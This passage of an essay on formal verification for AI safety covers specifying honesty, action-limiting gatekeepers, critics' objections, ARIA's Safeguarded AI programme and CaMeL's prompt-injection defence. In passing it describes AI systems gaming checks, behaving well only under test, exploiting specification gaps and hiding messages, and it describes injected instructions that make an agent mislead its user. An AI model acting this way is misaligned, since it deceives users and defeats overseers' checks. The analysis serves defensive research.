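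A developer could train a second network to read the assistant's internal state and report what it believes. The specification would then be at level 4, with a neural network standing for the concept of belief. But the proof would cover what the second network reports, which may differ from what the assistant believes. Mangal and colleagues had the same worry about using a network to judge whether two pictures look alike. If training rewards an assistant for passing the check, it may learn to pass without becoming honest. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general form of this risk as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

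They also recommend specifying the whole system when its components are hard to specify. A car's vision network has no formal definition of "pedestrian", but engineers can require the car to stay a certain distance from every object. Deception has no obvious equivalent to that distance requirement. One could require that no buyer pay more than a car is worth, but an honest assistant can't prevent a buyer from overpaying, and a deceptive one can mislead a buyer who still gets a good price.

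### Where the comparison with classifiers weakens

A robustness certificate guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same when its input is changed in the permitted ways. That is useful for a test image, which has an unaltered original and an agreed label. It is much less useful for an assistant, because most conversations have no original to compare them with and people may disagree about whether an answer was misleading. A specification of alignment therefore has to define what a good answer is.

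A classifier also only computes its output, while an attacker searches for inputs outside the perturbation set. A capable AI system that pursues a goal may itself search for actions that satisfy the specification but achieve something its designers would have forbidden. It needn't be hostile to do this. If the selective car assistant earns a commission on each sale, ordinary training could lead it to suggest only the items that passed, so a rare gap in the specification would come up often in practice.

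The possibility that a system recognizes tests and behaves well only during them is also one of the better arguments for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests have trouble ruling it out. A proof that covers every input in a set also covers inputs that look like real use, so recognizing a test doesn't help the system as long as real use stays inside the set.

The greatest difference is that a proof can limit a system's actions instead of its inputs. Suppose a gatekeeper allows an assistant to make payments only to accounts on a fixed list, and only up to £500. If the gatekeeper works and the assistant has no other way to pay, both limits hold for every prompt. The defender doesn't need to define a set of permitted rewordings, so none of the jailbreaks in the earlier section would break these limits.

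The difficulty returns when an action's effect depends on the world. A payment order includes the amount and recipient, but the effect of a message depends on who reads it. Deception is a hard case for a gatekeeper because the harmful action is an ordinary sentence.

Some advocates propose restricting even the choice of answer. If the AI has to prove that its solution is correct and that no other correct solution exists, it can only give that solution or decline. Each question then lets it communicate at most one bit of its own choosing, which leaves little room for hidden messages. If it could choose among k correct solutions, the limit would be log₂(k + 1) bits. Requiring a unique solution could work for a scheduling problem with a single best answer, but not for advice about a used car, which has no unique correct wording.

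### What the critics say

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of the landing software but had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

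This is correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept it when they define the guarantee relative to a world model. Such guarantees should therefore be described carefully, but the software is still worth verifying, because removing a fifth of the risk would be worthwhile on any mission.

Dickson also says advocates believe they can guarantee 0% failure rates for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of a British research programme in this area, replied that the approach doesn't depend on a 0% failure rate and that the specification may include probabilities of harm. The 2024 definition supports this reply, since it allows an upper bound on the probability of a violation. But a bound is useful only if it is low, unlike the one in the aircraft guarantee, which allowed a 6% chance of a near collision. A bound is also only as reliable as the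 probabilities in the world model.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

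Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. The six cases give both sides some support. In each, the failure lay in an assumption rather than in the logic of the proof, as Hatfield-Dodds would expect. But the gap was easier to find when the defender had written the assumption down. Anyone can check whether a printed pair of glasses fits inside an L2 ball, but a critic can't test a mere claim that a model is "robust" in this way. Moving the problem into written assumptions is therefore progress if more people can examine it there.

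Building a world model includes threat modelling, as the translation example shows, so the two are not really alternatives. The remaining disagreement is about how to divide the effort, and Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case for open-ended systems. For the car assistant, checking every case takes a few days of computing, while deciding what counts as deceiving a buyer has no obvious end.

### DNA and the size of the claim

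Critics and advocates have argued most concretely about machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal to require proof that the DNA these machines make is safe for humans, comparing it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson makes a similar point with a 2022 simulation of a single, unusually simple cell. The simulation covered 20 minutes of the cell's life and was close to the limit of what researchers could do, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

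Advocates reply that they meant a much narrower guarantee. Biosafety experts would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This property is realistic to verify, and it would stop an AI system from ordering an unlisted pathogen. But the problem of judging what is safe would move to the experts who write the list.

The broader claim that the critics address does come from Dalrymple and colleagues. They mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but they also list an AI system that estimates whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound, using "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as its world model. A reader could easily mistake a proof of the narrow property for a proof of the broad one, as happened with property 6 of the aircraft networks.

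### Designing systems that are easy to verify

Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen, replied to Dickson's essay that the difficulty of verifying arbitrary software is irrelevant, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". For example, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a programmer can easily write programs that obviously will.

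This works well for the car assistant. The menu and the fresh start after each question reduced an endless variety of conversations to about 21 million cases. The drawback is that an assistant that only reads out entries from a report doesn't need a language model. Similarly, Boniol and colleagues compressed the aircraft tables exactly without using a neural network.

Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers will still have to deal with the risks of machine learning systems. Omohundro's argument is sound for payments, access controls and lists of permitted sequences, where the designer can limit the possible actions, but it is much weaker for open conversation. Advocates have since conceded that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and say that power grids and supply chains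 are a better fit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system with a harmful plan needs to predict only the consequences of that plan, and can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict, whereas a verifier needs a model that holds for every plan the system might choose. The system's own model may also be encoded in its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

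### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed it with £59 million. Dalrymple, who first directed it, is now its technical adviser. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI can be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

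Ammann, the current director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has also moved the £18 million set aside for specialized machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that commercial models were expected to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

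ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason. The programme had planned another round of physical applications to show that a restricted way of deploying AI would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA cancelled the round because faster progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives no protection when people can run a copy of the model without it. The cancellation also supports Hatfield-Dodds's 2024 point that a plan to build only limited tools is unstable because somebody can easily turn a tool into an agent.

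ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and funds eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The call for proposals on its funding page asks for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team then attacks each verified system. Most of the robustness certificates in the earlier sections would have benefited from both requirements.

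Ammann cites a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But such a proof covers the software that an AI system writes or runs inside, not the AI system's own goals. Work on formal guarantees has therefore become more likely to produce useful ones, but less directly concerned with alignment.

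ARIA hasn't dropped the broader theory, and its *Funded projects* lists active work at the University of Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world". The planned certificates are meant to show that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification, so their value will also depend on the world model. The programme uses AI agents to write models and proofs, and how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, which Ammann names as an open question. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, but it can't detect whether an agent has left something important out of the world model.

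### What has been proved about learned systems

Some proofs do concern what a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of K numbers. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but soon becomes impossible as K grows. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million inputs for K = 4 and about 10³⁶ for K = 20.

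The alternative is to work out how the network finds the largest number and use that explanation to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

These are lower bounds on average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs, so they do not rule out an error on any particular input. Gross and colleagues also found a major obstacle to larger networks, which is that some of what a network computes looks like noise and has no simple explanation. The proof must assume the worst case for each such part, and these add up, much as the slack in interval bounds grows from layer to layer. A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), extended the approach to a type of layer that the first study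 had left out, but again in a small network with a simple arithmetic task. Nothing comparable exists for a property such as honesty in a large language model.

CaMeL, a defense for AI agents, offers a guarantee of more immediate use by leaving the language model unexplained. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an agent to read. CaMeL separates the user's request from such material as follows:

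1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model extracts information from emails and other untrusted text, but it cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, such as sending a file, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

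Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address but cannot add a step to the program. If the policy allows the report to go only to people who already have access to it, the interpreter blocks the agent from sending it to the attacker's address.

This protection holds for any text in the notes, a far larger set than the suffixes that Erase-and-Check covers. It can cover any text because it concerns how data flows, not what the text means. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

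CaMeL's guarantee, one of the most practical for AI agents, excludes attacks that change neither the program's steps nor the flow of data. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of an injected instruction that makes the assistant summarize an email incorrectly. An outsider can therefore cause the assistant to deceive the user without breaking any policy. CaMeL also trusts the user's own request, so it does not defend against jailbreaks, and it depends on someone writing suitable policies.

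### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong argument against verification. In reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification.

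AI has since exceeded that forecast about proving. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

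People can trust such a result without reading all 17 million lines of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can examine the checker instead. They still have to read the theorem, which is easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short, its terms have exact definitions, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century.

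No such agreement exists on "the assistant does not deceive its user". A faster prover could handle a larger menu or longer conversations, but it would prove that an assistant meets the flawed definition of deception as readily as a better one. Ammann argues more generally that, as proof becomes easier to scale, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit.

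AI can also help with the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticize specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the car assistant, an AI system could search for conversations that satisfy the formal rule, and a panel of buyers could judge whether the assistant had misled them. Tramèr and colleagues did much the same when they asked forty people to label digits inside a certified ball. Such a search would probably have found the leaking brake fluid, but it cannot show that no other flaw remains, and the panel still has to decide how much an honest assistant should volunteer.
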